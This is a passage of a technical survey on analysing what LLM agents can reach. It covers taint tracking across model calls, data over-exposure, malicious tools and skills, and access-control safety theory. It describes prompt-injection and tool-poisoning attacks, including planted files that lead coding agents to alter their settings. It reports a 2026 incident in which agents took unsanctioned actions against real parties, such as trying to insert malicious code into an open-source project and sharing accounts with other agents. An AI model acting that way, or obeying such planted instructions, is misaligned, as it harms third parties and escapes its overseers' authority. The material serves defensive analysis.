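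Even the strictest labelling can miss facts that the model infers. The authorization survey gives the example of an assistant that combines calendar, location, email and contact data and works out a relationship that no single tool disclosed. If every input is labelled "public", the inference is too, because a join produces a label only as strict as its inputs require.

### Why taint analysis stops at the model call

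Taint analysis marks values from chosen sources and follows them through a program to sensitive operations, called sinks. At each function call, it needs a summary of which inputs affect the output. Analysts can write one for a fixed library function, but a model may copy an input, translate it, reduce it to a yes or no, or ignore it, depending on the prompt. Xu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the NL/PL Divide*, point out that established tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep have no such summary for model calls. Without a summary, an analyst can only assume that every input affects the output or that none does.

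The PRISM method labels each value that a program inserts into a prompt by how much of it remains in the model's output. The scale has five levels, shown here with a salary record as the inserted value.

| Level | What survives | Possible output |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The wording | An email that quotes the salary |
| 3 | The meaning | The same facts in other words |
| 2 | A compressed version | A one-line summary of a team's pay |
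| 1 | A signal | "Yes" to whether someone earns over a limit |
| 0 | Nothing | A reply that doesn't depend on the record |

The scheme also distinguishes three forms of output: natural language, structured data such as JSON, and executable text such as code or a database query. Together these give 25 labels, including "fragment copy", "binary decision" and "code snippet", and one value can have several. Four labels mean that nothing passes through: "ignored", "missing context", "missing capabilities" and "policy refusal". If N is the set of these four and L(p) is the set of labels for value p, then

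p reaches the output ⇔ L(p) ⊄ N

A single label outside N counts as a flow. This rule should apply even to yes-or-no answers, because twenty of them can identify any whole-number salary up to a million.

Three language models from different companies labelled 8,119 pairs of inserted values and outputs from public Python programs, and the researchers kept each label that at least two models chose. In 93% of the pairs, some information from the inserted value reached the output. The labels rule out only 7% of possible flows, so PRISM adds a second check, in which a language model reads the program to see whether the output can reach the sink.

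The researchers tested PRISM on 353 pairs of a value and a sink. Human reviewers judged 110 of these pairs to be real flows. Precision is the share of reported flows that are real, recall is the share of real flows that a method reports, and F1 combines the two into one score. The last two methods were each tried with four models, and the table gives the result with the highest F1 for each method.

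| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume everything passes through | 31.2% | 100% | 47.5% |
| Ask a language model directly | 58.1% | 68.2% | 62.8% |
| PRISM | 72.5% | 93.6% | 81.7% |

PRISM's percentages correspond to 39 false alarms, down from 243, and seven missed flows, but the paper's error analysis lists 17 of each. An earlier version of the paper, which used 24 labels and a single labelling model, reported an F1 of 92.3% on 353 pairs.

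For a developer looking for bugs, cutting false alarms from 243 to 39 is worth seven misses. The misses matter more for an "unreachable" verdict, and the labels may be one cause of them. The labels describe what a model did with a plausible value, but an attacker would choose a value that the model is less likely to ignore. Four of the 30 test pairs labelled "ignored" were real flows. After one security fix in the agent framework OpenClaw, the label changed to "policy refusal", so an "unreachable" verdict there depends on the model continuing to refuse.

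Xu and colleagues therefore claim soundness only relative to the labels. They also evaluated only single model calls and left chains of calls to future work. Agents make chains of calls, and a salary that does not affect the output of one call stays in the context for the next.

### Influence without copied text

Data can affect a tool call without appearing in it. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a poisoned search result contains a false rule that the agent must upload its results to an outside address before doing anything else. The agent obeys and uploads its own research. A search for copied text finds nothing suspicious in the uploaded material, even though the poisoned page caused the upload.

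NeuroTaint, an auditor, reads the log of a finished run. It first checks whether the arguments of a sensitive call contain content copied or paraphrased from a suspected source. If it finds none, it replaces the source with neutral text and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call. It also saves labels with stored memories, so it can connect a document from one session to a report written days later.

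NeuroTaint had a precision of 92.1% and a recall of 93.5% on 400 scenarios that the researchers wrote for 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios have a real flow, and the other half have a source and a sink but no flow between them. Fides, which in this test reported a flow whenever it found a known path from source to sink, had a precision of 50.5% and a recall of 54.0%. Its low precision is expected, given how many scenarios have no flow. Its low recall is more surprising for a cautious method. Of its 92 misses, 40 came from four frameworks in which it reported nothing, so many of the paths were probably missing from its analysis.

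NeuroTaint missed 13 flows, mostly where repeated paraphrasing had weakened the resemblance to the original text. Because it works from logs, it can explain what happened in one run but can't establish what could happen in another.

### Sending more data than the task needs

Agents can disclose too much without an attacker. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, describe a user who asks an agent to email a payment date and amount to an auditor. The file-reading tool returns the whole transaction record, and the agent's email includes the card number and security code. They call this data over-exposure and define it as

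D_OE = (D_trans \ (D_nec ∪ D_int)) ∩ D_total

where D_total is what the source returned, D_trans is what the agent sent, D_int is what the user meant to send, and D_nec is what the receiving tool needs for the task.

AgentRaft searches for such cases in four steps:

1. It builds a cross-tool call graph, with an edge from one tool to another if the first tool's output could be an input to the second. A check of data types removes incompatible pairs, and a language model then removes pairs that make no sense together.
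2. It lists the paths without loops from tools that return user data to tools that send data to third parties.
3. It writes five user requests for each path, naming only some of the available data fields, and runs the agent on them.
4. It tracks the remaining fields through the run, and three language models vote on whether the task needed each field that the agent sent.

An edge from run-query to send-email would combine the return edge from run-query to the operations agent with that agent's subsequent call to send-email. Such edges do not mean that one tool calls another.

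The researchers collected 6,675 tools from a public marketplace, but tested four agents that they built themselves, with 121 functions in total. Over-exposure occurred on 347 of 608 paths (57%) and in 1,158 of 3,035 requests (38%). Those 1,158 requests sent 2,756 fields, of which 1,803 (65%) were unnecessary. The share across all requests must be lower, because the 65% excludes requests with no over-exposure. The test data were artificial, with personal details placed next to the requested fields. The agents, all running GPT-5.1, often failed to separate those details from the requested fields, but the results don't establish how often this happens in ordinary use.

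A narrower summary of what passes through the language model avoids many false connections but can miss real ones. For the software-development agent, assuming that everything passes through would connect all 1,260 ordered pairs of its 36 functions. AgentRaft reported 107 edges in its call graph, of which 101 were correct, and missed ten correct edges. Across all four agents, its precision was 96.5% and its recall 93.8%.

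That recall probably overstates the graph's coverage against an attacker. The language model removes pairs that have no sensible connection, such as the paper's example of reading an email and then reading a file. People rarely need to give an email's text to a file reader, but a hostile email could tell the agent which file to open, and the graph would have no edge for that. Lin and colleagues suggest using the graph to verify before deployment that no data can pass from a sensitive source to a public sink, but a graph with missing edges can't support that conclusion.

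### Tools that take or change other tools' data

A malicious tool can exploit the same edges without access to any other tool. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) notes that tools in LangChain and LlamaIndex are not allowed to read each other's results directly. The agent passes the data between them, so a malicious tool only has to get the agent to call it at the right moment.

Its description can do this by presenting it as a helper for another tool. One of the researchers' test tools is described as preparing the input for a YouTube search. The agent calls it before searching, and it changes the search terms so that a query about a political candidate returns videos about a scandal. Another supposedly validates stock data but raises the prices by 10%. A third supposedly checks a location and takes the user's current address as an argument, which the agent fills in from its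 context. The first two pollute data that other tools use or produce, and the third harvests data.

The researchers' scanner, Chord, generates such tools automatically and tests them with agents running GPT-4o. They tried it on 66 real tools and counted an attack as successful if it worked in at least one of five attempts. Agents called the malicious tool before or after 50 of the 66. It harvested data related to 48 and polluted the input or output of 45.

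The weakness is in how the agent passes data between tools, and the 66 tools themselves may have no flaws. The experiment assumes that the developer has installed the malicious tool. Given that, the outcome follows from the data graph. Suppose the operations agent gets a new tool that claims to check email addresses and can call nothing else. The payroll table's owner would not find it by searching the call graph backwards from the table, because the tool has no path to the table. A forward search of the data graph from payroll would find it, because anything the operations agent reads can be passed to the tool as an argument.

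### Impossible paths through a shared tool

Some false alarms come from the way the search treats returns, not from assumptions about the model. Suppose the company adds a translation tool for the operations agent and for a newsletter agent that publishes to the website. The tool returns each translation to the agent that requested it, so it has a return edge to both. An ordinary search then finds this path:

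payroll table → run-query → operations agent → translation → newsletter agent → website

No run can follow this path if the tool keeps nothing between calls. The tool returns text from the operations agent to that same agent, but the search has combined one agent's call with the other agent's return.

Ordinary programs have the same problem. In an example from Chong's (2010) lecture slides on program analysis, a main program calls the procedure p twice, with the values 7 and 42. The graph contains a path that enters p from the first call but returns to the site of the second. Restricting the search to realizable paths, in which each return goes back to its matching call, excludes this path.

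The standard technique treats calls and returns as matching parentheses, as in *Program Analysis via Multiple Context Free Language Reachability* (2024). The edge from the operations agent to the translation tool is labelled (₁ and the edge back is labelled )₁. The newsletter agent's edges are labelled (₂ and )₂. The analysis accepts a path that contains (₁ )₁ but rejects the path to the website, which contains (₁ )₂. It must also accept a return with no earlier call on the path, because data can start inside a tool, as the salaries in run-query do.

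The greater precision takes more computation, because general algorithms for matched paths can take time proportional to the cube of the number of nodes. For a graph with 10,000 nodes and 100,000 edges, that could mean around a trillion steps, compared with about 110,000 for the ordinary search. A second set of brackets can match what a program writes to a field with what it later reads from the same field, which would help with a memory store that several agents use under different keys. No algorithm can enforce both kinds of matching exactly for every graph, so practical tools approximate.

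Matching is also unsafe if the shared component keeps data between calls. A translation tool that caches earlier texts could return one agent's text to the other. A specialist agent with persistent memory could let salaries from one conversation influence its answer in the next, which would make the path to the website real. An analyst should therefore reject mismatched paths only through components known to keep nothing between calls, and assume that data entering any other component can leave by any of its edges.

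## Connections that agents create while running

A correct graph can become wrong within a day if a server adds a tool, an employee installs a skill, or an agent starts a helper. These changes create paths that no earlier search could have found.

### Four ways the graph can change

A change can add an edge between two known nodes, add a node, add a rule that combines several nodes, or alter what a tool does while its name stays the same. The table gives an example of each. Every row starts from the original graph, in which the intake agent reaches eight nodes.

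| Change | Example | Nodes the intake agent reaches |
|---|---|---|
| New edge | The intake agent gains a handoff to the archive agent | 11 |
| New node | The operations agent starts a helper that can call delete-records | 10 |
| New rule | The finance team starts paying any refund requested by email with a valid account number | 9 |
| Changed tool | After an update, ticket-search starts the archive agent when it finds old tickets | 11 |

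Adding any one of 24 absent edges would let the intake agent reach delete-records. Sixteen of them lead to one of the two unused agents, and adding any one of these sixteen, such as the new handoff, brings all three missing nodes within reach. The other eight lead directly to delete-records and would add only that tool.

The helper connects the operations agent to delete-records, although there is no edge between the two. A reviewer who watched only the 24 pairs would see no change.

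The refund rule has two conditions, access to the customer database and access to send-email. When both are met, the rule adds a new node, a paid refund. The rule comes from a finance department decision that changes no agent, tool or permission, so a scan of the agents' software would not find it.

The update to ticket-search is just another edge in the graph, but it has its own row because it is harder to notice. Comparing the old tool names with the new ones would show no difference.

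Changes can also remove access, which makes an old "reachable" result out of date. Added access is usually the greater concern, because only it can make an "unreachable" result wrong.

### Tool lists that change

Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers may change their tools at any time. The protocol's current specification, *Tools* (2026), also lets a server return different tool lists for different credentials. A server could show a delete-records tool only to callers with permission to delete. An auditor who requests the list under a personal login may therefore get a shorter list than the agent does.

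The July 2026 revision of the standard made lists easier to record in one respect, because they no longer vary between connections (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A list must also not change as a side effect of an earlier request on the same connection. Two requests with the same credentials at the same moment should now get the same answer.

Even so, a recorded list can be stale. Each list comes with a lifetime during which an application may reuse it, five minutes in the specification's examples. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) calls this lifetime a "freshness hint" because the server may change its tools before it ends. If a refresh fails, the application may keep using the expired list. Long lists arrive in pages, and if the list changes between one page and the next, the combined list can have duplicates or gaps.

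Under the current Model Context Protocol, a server that supports change notices should send one when its tools change, but only to applications that subscribe. Some applications have ignored these notices. In *MCP*, a thread on the user forum of the code editor Cursor, a user describes servers that offer only a login tool at first and add the others once the user has logged in. If the editor ignores the notice, the user has to restart the session to get the new tools, so the new edges may appear long after the change that caused them.

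Tool search leaves the graph unchanged. By default, agents built with Anthropic's development kit see only a summary of the available tools and search for the ones they need. Each search loads up to five tools from a catalogue of up to 10,000. Anthropic explains that the developer supplies all the definitions beforehand and that the search affects only which of them are in the model's context. The agent can therefore reach the whole catalogue from the start, and the graph needs an edge to every tool in it. An auditor who collected tool names from the contexts of past runs could miss most of the tools.

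An example in the kit's documentation connects to a remote server and uses a wildcard to approve all its tools in advance. The wildcard would presumably also cover any tool the server adds later.

### Tools that agents write

Some agents can make their own tools. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes InstrMCP, a server through which coding agents operate laboratory instruments. No fixed set of tools could cover every experiment, so the server accepts new ones during a session. A new tool consists of a Python function, a list of its parameters and a description for the model. The server loads the function into the running notebook, a document in which the agent and the scientist both execute code. The function can then use every library and instrument that the notebook has open. The server also saves the tool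 to disk and reloads it after a restart.

The new tool becomes a node in the graph, with edges to everything in the notebook. But an agent that can already run code there could use the same instruments without the tool, so the tool may not give it access to anything more. The more important effect is that later sessions start with the tool on their list, even if nobody working in them has seen its code.

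InstrMCP has three permission modes. In the strictest, the agent can only read. In the second, the scientist must approve each notebook change or code execution. In the third, the server approves everything automatically. New tools follow the same rules, and a scanner checks their code for dangerous patterns. The researchers have not tested the scanner against attackers and say a determined attacker could evade it. For their benchmark, they deleted all saved tools before each task so that one run's tools could not affect the next.

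It is unclear how such a server fits MCP's new rule against side effects, because an agent registers a new tool by making a request.

### Helpers, found credentials and stored text

Starting a helper always adds a node. If the helper has only its parent's tools and runs under the same account, the parent's reachable set grows by just that node. A helper with its own tools or account also adds their edges, as the one with delete-records did. Discovery is harder to plan for, because an agent that finds another agent in a directory or through a public message gains an edge that nobody could have drawn beforehand, and the company may not know what tools the other agent has.

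Credentials in ordinary data can also open new paths. Suppose that someone pasted an administrator's password into a note in the customer database. Run-query can return the note to the operations agent, but the agent also needs a tool that can log in with the password:

password ∧ login tool → administrator account

Neither of the operations agent's tools can log in to other systems, so the agent cannot reach the account until someone gives it a browser or a shell. An analyst who read only code and configuration would miss this rule's first condition, because finding it would require searching the contents of every data store the agent can read.

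Many agents read memory or instruction files when they start, so an agent that can write to one of these files can influence every later session that reads it, including those of other agents. The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) reports on research by Anthropic and EPFL, a Swiss university, in which harmful content spread between agents this way. A one-paragraph warning almost stopped the spread by changing how the agents behaved, but the connections remain because a warned agent can still write to the file.

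Configuration files matter even more because they can specify which servers an agent connects to and which commands run when it starts. An agent that writes to such a file can add edges for every later session, so an edge from an agent to its own configuration file represents any edge the file could create.

### Why a shell needs different treatment

A shell runs whatever commands the agent gives it, and a code-execution tool has much the same effect. Either one lets the agent start any program its account may run, open any file the account may read and contact any machine the network allows. The agent can also write new programs and run them.

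If an agent has a shell, the other tools on its list are a poor guide to what it can do. Removing its send-email tool, for example, does not stop it from sending email if the machine can connect to a mail server.

Suppose the company gives the operations agent a shell on the machine that runs run-query. Like any program on that machine, the shell can log in as the service account. It therefore has its own edge to the account, so deleting run-query no longer stops the intake agent from reaching payroll. If the server behind delete-records accepts requests from that machine without a login, the intake agent can now reach that tool too.

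An analyst can still build an over-approximation by treating the shell as a catch-all node, with edges to the account it runs under and to every system the machine can contact. The analyst then lists the account's rights and the network's rules instead of the agent's tools. This takes more work and may produce a very large set, but the tool list can't show that anything is unreachable.

Many agents have a shell. Anthropic's kit loads its shell tool, Bash, at the start of a session, so the agent does not have to find it. General coding products such as Claude Code, which AgentFlow's analysis excludes, rely on a shell for much of their work.

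### What 6,309 skills can do

Many skills include shell commands. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skill listings from two public marketplaces, 3,947 from skillsmp and 2,362 from ClawHub. The researchers scanned the listings between July 28 and August 25, 2026. They left out the most popular skills, which already receive close attention, and those that nobody uses, so the percentages describe this sample and not either marketplace as a whole. One publisher supplied 266 of the listings.

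In the static phase, a language model read every file in each skill's folder and recorded what the skill could do. Other checks looked for problems such as passwords in the code and examined the outside packages the skill used. In the sandbox phase, an agent ran the skill in an isolated environment while software recorded the programs, tool calls and network connections. For most listings, a model from another company then assessed the record.

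The researchers ran all but three of the skills. Two earlier studies ran only the skills that an initial analysis had picked out. That method can miss a powerful but well-meant skill.

| The files contain evidence that the skill can | Share of listings |
|---|---|
| run shell commands | 50% |
| read files | 35% |
| write files | 31% |
| send data over the network | 31% |
| read credentials | 13% |

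Seven in ten listings had at least one capability that the researchers class as elevated, but only 5.4% were judged malicious or suspicious. An exposure score rates how much damage a skill's capabilities could allow. Of the 1,621 skills at the two highest exposure levels, 1,306 were judged benign, so a review that looked only for hostile skills would pass four-fifths of this group.

A skill uses the session's ambient authority, which is the set of rights a program has because of the account or session it runs in. If an agent already has a shell, a skill that runs shell commands adds no resource to the agent's reachable set, but it lets another author tell the agent how to use its access. An agent without a shell can't run the skill's scripts, but a user may turn on code execution to make the skill work, which adds the catch-all node to the graph.

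### What skill authors declare

A skill's author can approve tools in advance by listing them in an optional field, although the field looks like a statement of permissions. At least one major agent runs the listed tools without asking the user, and all other tools remain available.

Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header, or 12.7%, filled in the field. Pandey and colleagues compared these declarations with the capabilities they had inferred from the files:

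- 457 skills (59%) left out something they could do.
- 304 (39%) listed something they did not appear to need.
- 166 (22%) matched.

The groups add up to more than 100% because 157 skills had both errors. Skill authors most often left out shell commands and network access. The format has no term for reading credentials, so the researchers excluded that capability from the comparison.

The 59% applies only to skills with a declaration, and those 457 skills are about 7% of the whole sample. The figure also depends heavily on the mix of marketplaces, since 88% of ClawHub skills with a declaration understated their capabilities, compared with 31% on skillsmp. Almost nine in ten skills declare nothing, so treating an undeclared capability as absent would produce far more errors than the inaccurate declarations do.

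Understating a skill's capabilities misleads reviewers, but the user still gets confirmation prompts for whatever the author omitted. Overstating them has a more direct effect on what can happen in a session, because it removes prompts for tools the skill doesn't need.

### Where the static and sandbox evidence differ

The two phases often flagged different skills. In this table, "risk" covers dangerous capabilities and practices, whatever the author's intentions.

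| Phase that flagged the skill | Malicious intent | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 11 | 978 |
| Static only | 292 | 1,653 |
| Sandbox only | 33 | 708 |
| At least one | 336 | 3,339 |

The two phases agreed on only 29% of the skills that either one flagged as risky. The static phase, which reads a skill's files, is better at finding what the skill could bring in. It reported unvetted outside components in 703 listings, while the sandbox phase reported them in one. Running the skill in the sandbox is better for detecting problems that spread beyond the component where they began, which the sandbox phase reported in 730 listings and the static phase in 526. Merging the two sets of findings is therefore safer than keeping only those they share.

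The gap is largest for shell use. Half the listings had files showing evidence of shell capability, but the sandbox recorded shell use in only 518, about one in twelve. A lower figure is expected because a single run follows few of a skill's possible paths. In a smaller group with control runs, shell use appeared in every control, so some of the recorded use may have come from the testing agent.

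The study also reports 518 listings with recorded reads of environment settings and 518 listings that a second language model analyzed in the static phase. The match may be a coincidence, or the software may have recorded these events for only one batch. The one-in-twelve figure is weak evidence of how often skills use a shell.

The 50% figure also has limits and is best treated as a rough estimate. It comes from a language model's reading of the files, with no independent set of correct answers to check it against. Three of the study's five authors work for Metano Labs, which built the scanner. Repeated scans gave the same verdict on intent in 84% of 89 cases. The researchers read 140 benign skills in full and found no missed threats, but this checked the verdicts on intent, not the capability labels.

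Skills can also change after a scan. Of the 2,871 listings that use outside packages, 2,830 include at least one package without a fixed version. The package's author can change what the skill does without changing the skill's own files. One group of skills also has a setup script that writes lasting agent configuration. The sandbox never ran this script because no instruction in those skills mentions it.

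### Skills that become dangerous together

A new skill can combine with those an agent already has. Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026), in *Scan Before You Install*, give the example of a backup skill that copies login keys into a shared folder and a debugging skill that uploads recent files from that folder to a public service. Each has a legitimate purpose. Once both are installed, an attacker who can influence the agent may get it to use one after the other and publish the keys. In the graph, the second installation adds a rule:

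backup skill ∧ debugging skill → public keys

The researchers built a scanner that checks whether adding a skill to an installed set opens such a path. They tested its parts on a benchmark of skill sets, 267 of them risky. Fixed rules, which follow connections such as shared files and calls from one skill to another, found 146 of the risky sets, or 55%. When a language model also proposed connections based on the skills' instructions, the share rose to 99%, with some additional false alarms. Many of the connections between skills are therefore described in ordinary prose, which a conventional code analyzer would miss.

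Such combinations were uncommon. The scanner found two among 1,587 skills from popular GitHub repositories, while analysts confirmed 53 weaknesses within single skills. An installation contains only some of those skills, so the risk to its owner depends on which ones are installed together.

### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

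Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included at least one such action. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, so the 19 are not independent events.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and they did not break out of their test environment. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, meaning that the agents' access was broader than the authority people meant to give them. In a containment failure, by contrast, an agent defeats the controls around it. For a reachability analysis, the open internet is a catch-all node like the shell. A graph of the test would have contained an edge to it, and the people and projects that the agents targeted were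 all reachable through that edge.

One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found the accounts and used them. Isolation within AISI's own systems could not prevent this, because the agents connected through a public website.

AISI cautions against generalizing from the ten runs. It had switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and a configuration error in some runs led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the intended limits. The agents were not specifically told not to use the internet this way, and it is unclear when they understood that their targets were real. The incident shows that the access existed and that agents used it, but not how often this would happen elsewhere.

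Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published in October 2026, reports the second incident. The security company found a file on a customer's computer with planted instructions telling a coding agent to change its own configuration and install a malicious package. Forever Security's software stopped the agent before any of the package's code ran.

The researchers then tested the planted file with OpenAI's Codex, mostly with a harmless program in place of the malicious one. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Codex ran the program in more than 90% of attempts. With a different file that the researchers wrote themselves, Anthropic's Claude Code made a harmful settings change about half the time. These rates come from Forever Security's own tests, and the company sells protection against such attacks.

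The change to Codex's settings applies to the whole computer, so every later session runs the attacker's command, whichever project the user opens. One write to a file therefore creates a lasting edge from each of those sessions to the attacker's program. A graph built from a project's own code and configuration would not include that edge, because nothing in the project has changed.

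## What can be decided when the graph can change

The future graph can be predictable even if agents gain tools, helpers and credentials while running. If an analyst knows the rules for creating edges and the list of nodes is fixed, the computation can include those rules and still end at a least fixed point. If agents can create nodes without limit, some sets of rules have a fast exact test and others have no exact test. If nobody knows the rules, no computation on the graph can determine what an agent will be able to reach.

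### Known rules and a fixed list of nodes

Suppose the company's platform lets agents add edges under two rules:

- Sharing: an agent that can hand off to another agent may add any of that agent's tools to its own list.
- Mailbox: an agent that can call send-email may hand off to any other agent, because every agent accepts tasks by email.

Let E₀ be the eleven edges of the original graph. For any set of edges E, define

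K(E) = E₀ ∪ {e : some rule can create e when the edges in E are present}

K acts on sets of edges as F acted on sets of nodes. It is monotone because both rules require only that certain edges be present, so applying it repeatedly from the empty set leads to its least fixed point.

| Application of K | New edges | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the original eleven | 11 |
| 2 | intake agent → send-email, run-query; operations agent → ticket-search, archive agent, cleanup agent; archive agent → delete-records | 17 |
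| 3 | intake agent → archive agent, cleanup agent; operations agent → delete-records | 20 |
| 4 | intake agent → delete-records | 21 |
| 5 | none | 21 |

In the final graph, the intake agent reaches all eleven nodes. The archive agent still reaches only itself, the cleanup agent and delete-records. If the platform has no other rules, the archive agent can never reach payroll, whatever order the agents act in. This is a stronger result than finding payroll unreachable in the original graph, because the next new edge could change that finding.

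The mailbox rule causes all the problems. With sharing alone, the computation stops at 15 edges and no agent's reachable set changes, because sharing only shortens existing paths.

Each rule is a Horn clause whose conditions and conclusion are edges, so the counter algorithm for joint requirements can do this computation too. The computation must finish because eleven nodes allow at most 110 edges.

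### Rules that require an edge to be absent

Some rules apply only when an edge is missing. For example, a company might let an employee prepare paychecks or authorize them, but not both. Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) study such rules in *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model*. Next Generation Access Control (NGAC) is a US standard that represents permissions as a directed graph. The graph connects users to attributes such as "teacher", and attributes to resources. Commands add and delete nodes and edges. They call a system safe if no sequence of commands can give a user access that the user lacked at the start.

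The analysis assumes that the set of possible nodes is finite and that each command makes one change. It starts from a "supergraph", which contains everything the create commands could add if their conditions were ignored. Every graph the system can produce is part of the supergraph, so if the supergraph has no path from a user to a resource, the user can never gain access to that resource. Building and searching the supergraph takes polynomial time, meaning time limited by a fixed power of the input's size.

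A path in the supergraph can still be a false alarm if it needs two edges that can never exist together. Tan and colleagues prove that the exact safety question is coNP-complete, so it has no polynomial-time method unless P = NP. Their proof uses the problem of colouring a network's points with three colours so that no two linked points match. They build a graph in which an access path must use one of three edges for each point, one edge per colour. If two points are linked, their edges of the same colour can never exist together. A complete path can therefore exist only if the network has a valid colouring.

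Tan and colleagues' algorithm goes through every selection of compatible edges that can't be extended with another edge. With m edges there can be as many as 3^(m/3) such selections, and this worst case occurs when the edges form groups of three mutually exclusive edges. For example, the edges that make a user a teacher, a student or a staff member form one group if the user can have only one of those roles. Twenty such groups give about 3.5 billion selections. They expect real organizations to have many small groups like this, though they have not yet tested the algorithm on real data.

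### The access matrix and its safety question

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976), the classic study of changing permissions, allows unlimited new nodes. It describes a system by an access matrix P, with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Subjects also count as objects. The cell P[s, o] holds the rights that s has to o, so the matrix is another way of writing a graph with labelled edges.

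A finite list of commands changes the matrix. Each command checks that certain rights are present and then carries out a fixed series of operations, which can enter or delete a right and create or destroy a subject or object. Two commands for agents might be:

- start-helper(a, h): create subject h, and enter "handoff" into P[a, h].
- share-tool(a, h, t): if P[a, h] contains "handoff" and P[a, t] contains "call", enter "call" into P[h, t].

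The safety question is whether any sequence of commands can enter a given right into a cell that doesn't already contain it. Harrison and colleagues call this a leak, although many leaks are harmless because people share files on purpose. To check a planned grant, they suggest first deleting from the matrix any subjects whom the owner trusts not to pass the right on. Otherwise the answer would always be "unsafe", because the owner can share the right.

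With only the two commands above, an analyst can answer the question for delete-records by hand. The cleanup agent holds the right to call it and can share that right with the archive agent and with new helpers, which can share it with their own helpers. No agent in this group has a handoff to the intake agent, the operations agent or their helpers, and start-helper creates handoffs only to new nodes. The right therefore stays inside the group, even though there are infinitely many possible future graphs.

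### Why no algorithm can answer every case

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every set of commands and every starting matrix. They did it by building a computer out of permissions. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table. No algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever enter its final state. The proof turns any machine into an access matrix:

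1. Each tape cell becomes a subject. Each subject has the right "own" over the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself. The subject at the machine's current position also holds a right that represents the machine's state, and the last subject holds a right called "end".
3. Each entry in the machine's table becomes a command. Suppose the entry for state q and symbol X is to write Y, move left and switch to state p. The command checks for q and X, deletes both, enters Y in the same place and enters p for the subject to the left.
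4. When the machine moves past the last cell, a command creates a new subject and moves "end" to it.

At most one command can run at any time, so the matrix follows the machine exactly. The right that represents the final state leaks if and only if the machine enters that state. An algorithm that decided safety would therefore also decide whether any given Turing machine enters its final state, which no algorithm can do. Using a separate algorithm for each set of commands would not avoid the problem. A universal Turing machine can run any other machine's program, so the commands that simulate it form a single system whose safety no algorithm can decide for every starting matrix.

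The proof needs new subjects because the Turing machine's tape is unbounded. Without create commands, a matrix has finitely many possible states, so a search through them would eventually finish. But eleven nodes and one kind of edge already allow 2¹¹⁰ graphs, more than 10³³. Harrison and colleagues prove that the problem without create commands is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Real computers have finite memory, so safety is decidable for them in principle, but it can still be hard to decide.

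Safety is also decidable if each command performs only one operation, a restriction called "mono-operational". In that case new nodes are interchangeable, so the shortest sequence of commands that causes a leak has a bounded length. For any one set of commands the test takes polynomial time, but the problem is NP-complete if the commands are part of the input. The restriction rules out most useful systems. Start-helper, for example, breaks it by creating a node and entering a right in the same command.

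### Two corrections to the 1976 paper

In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found two errors in the original arguments, one of which several textbooks had copied. Tan and colleagues say that review directly inspired them to define NGAC safety so carefully.

The first error is in the proof for mono-operational systems. The proof ignores all deletions, on the grounds that commands cannot test for the absence of a right. Suppose an agent already has the right to query payroll, and one command removes that right while another restores it. Restoring the right is a leak under the 1976 definition, and it can happen only after the deletion. Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof by allowing for such deletions, and the result still holds.

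The other error concerns questions about a single object, such as whether a right to the payroll table can leak. Harrison and colleagues' method for converting these into the general question fails in several cases, for example when someone destroys the object and creates it again. Tripunitara and Li give a valid conversion in the opposite direction, which shows that questions about a single object are undecidable too.

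They also propose a definition they consider closer to what people mean by safety. Under it, a system is unsafe if a right ever appears in a cell that did not contain it at the start, counting only the states of the matrix between commands. Taking away payroll access and giving it back no longer counts as a problem. But the definition also misses any right that a command enters and deletes before it finishes. Harrison and colleagues deliberately counted such rights, because a program could read the data in between. One query to the payroll table may be enough to do the damage, so the older definition is better for temporary access.

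### Take-grant: unlimited nodes and a fast answer

According to Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, researchers developed the take-grant model in response to the undecidability result. Instead of allowing any commands, it fixes four rules. Bishop (1988), in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, states them for a graph in which edges carry rights, including the special rights t (take) and g (grant). In each rule, x must be a subject:

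- Take: if x has t over y, and y has a right to z, then x may copy that right for itself.
- Grant: if x has g over y, and x has a right to z, then x may copy that right to y.
- Create: x may create a new node and give itself any rights over it.
- Remove: x may give up any of its rights to another node.

Suppose the intake agent has t over the operations agent, because the platform lets agents borrow tools from those they hand off to. The operations agent has the right to call run-query:

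intake agent —t→ operations agent —call→ run-query

The intake agent applies the take rule, which adds one edge:

intake agent —call→ run-query

The intake agent can now reach payroll without the operations agent, so removing the handoff between them no longer blocks its access. The operations agent did not have to do anything, because the agent that takes a right starts the step. This step is theft under Snyder's definition, which is gaining a right without any original owner granting it.

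Rights can also travel against the direction of the t edge if both agents cooperate. Say the operations agent wants ticket-search, which only the intake agent can call:

1. The operations agent creates a helper and gives itself t and g over it.
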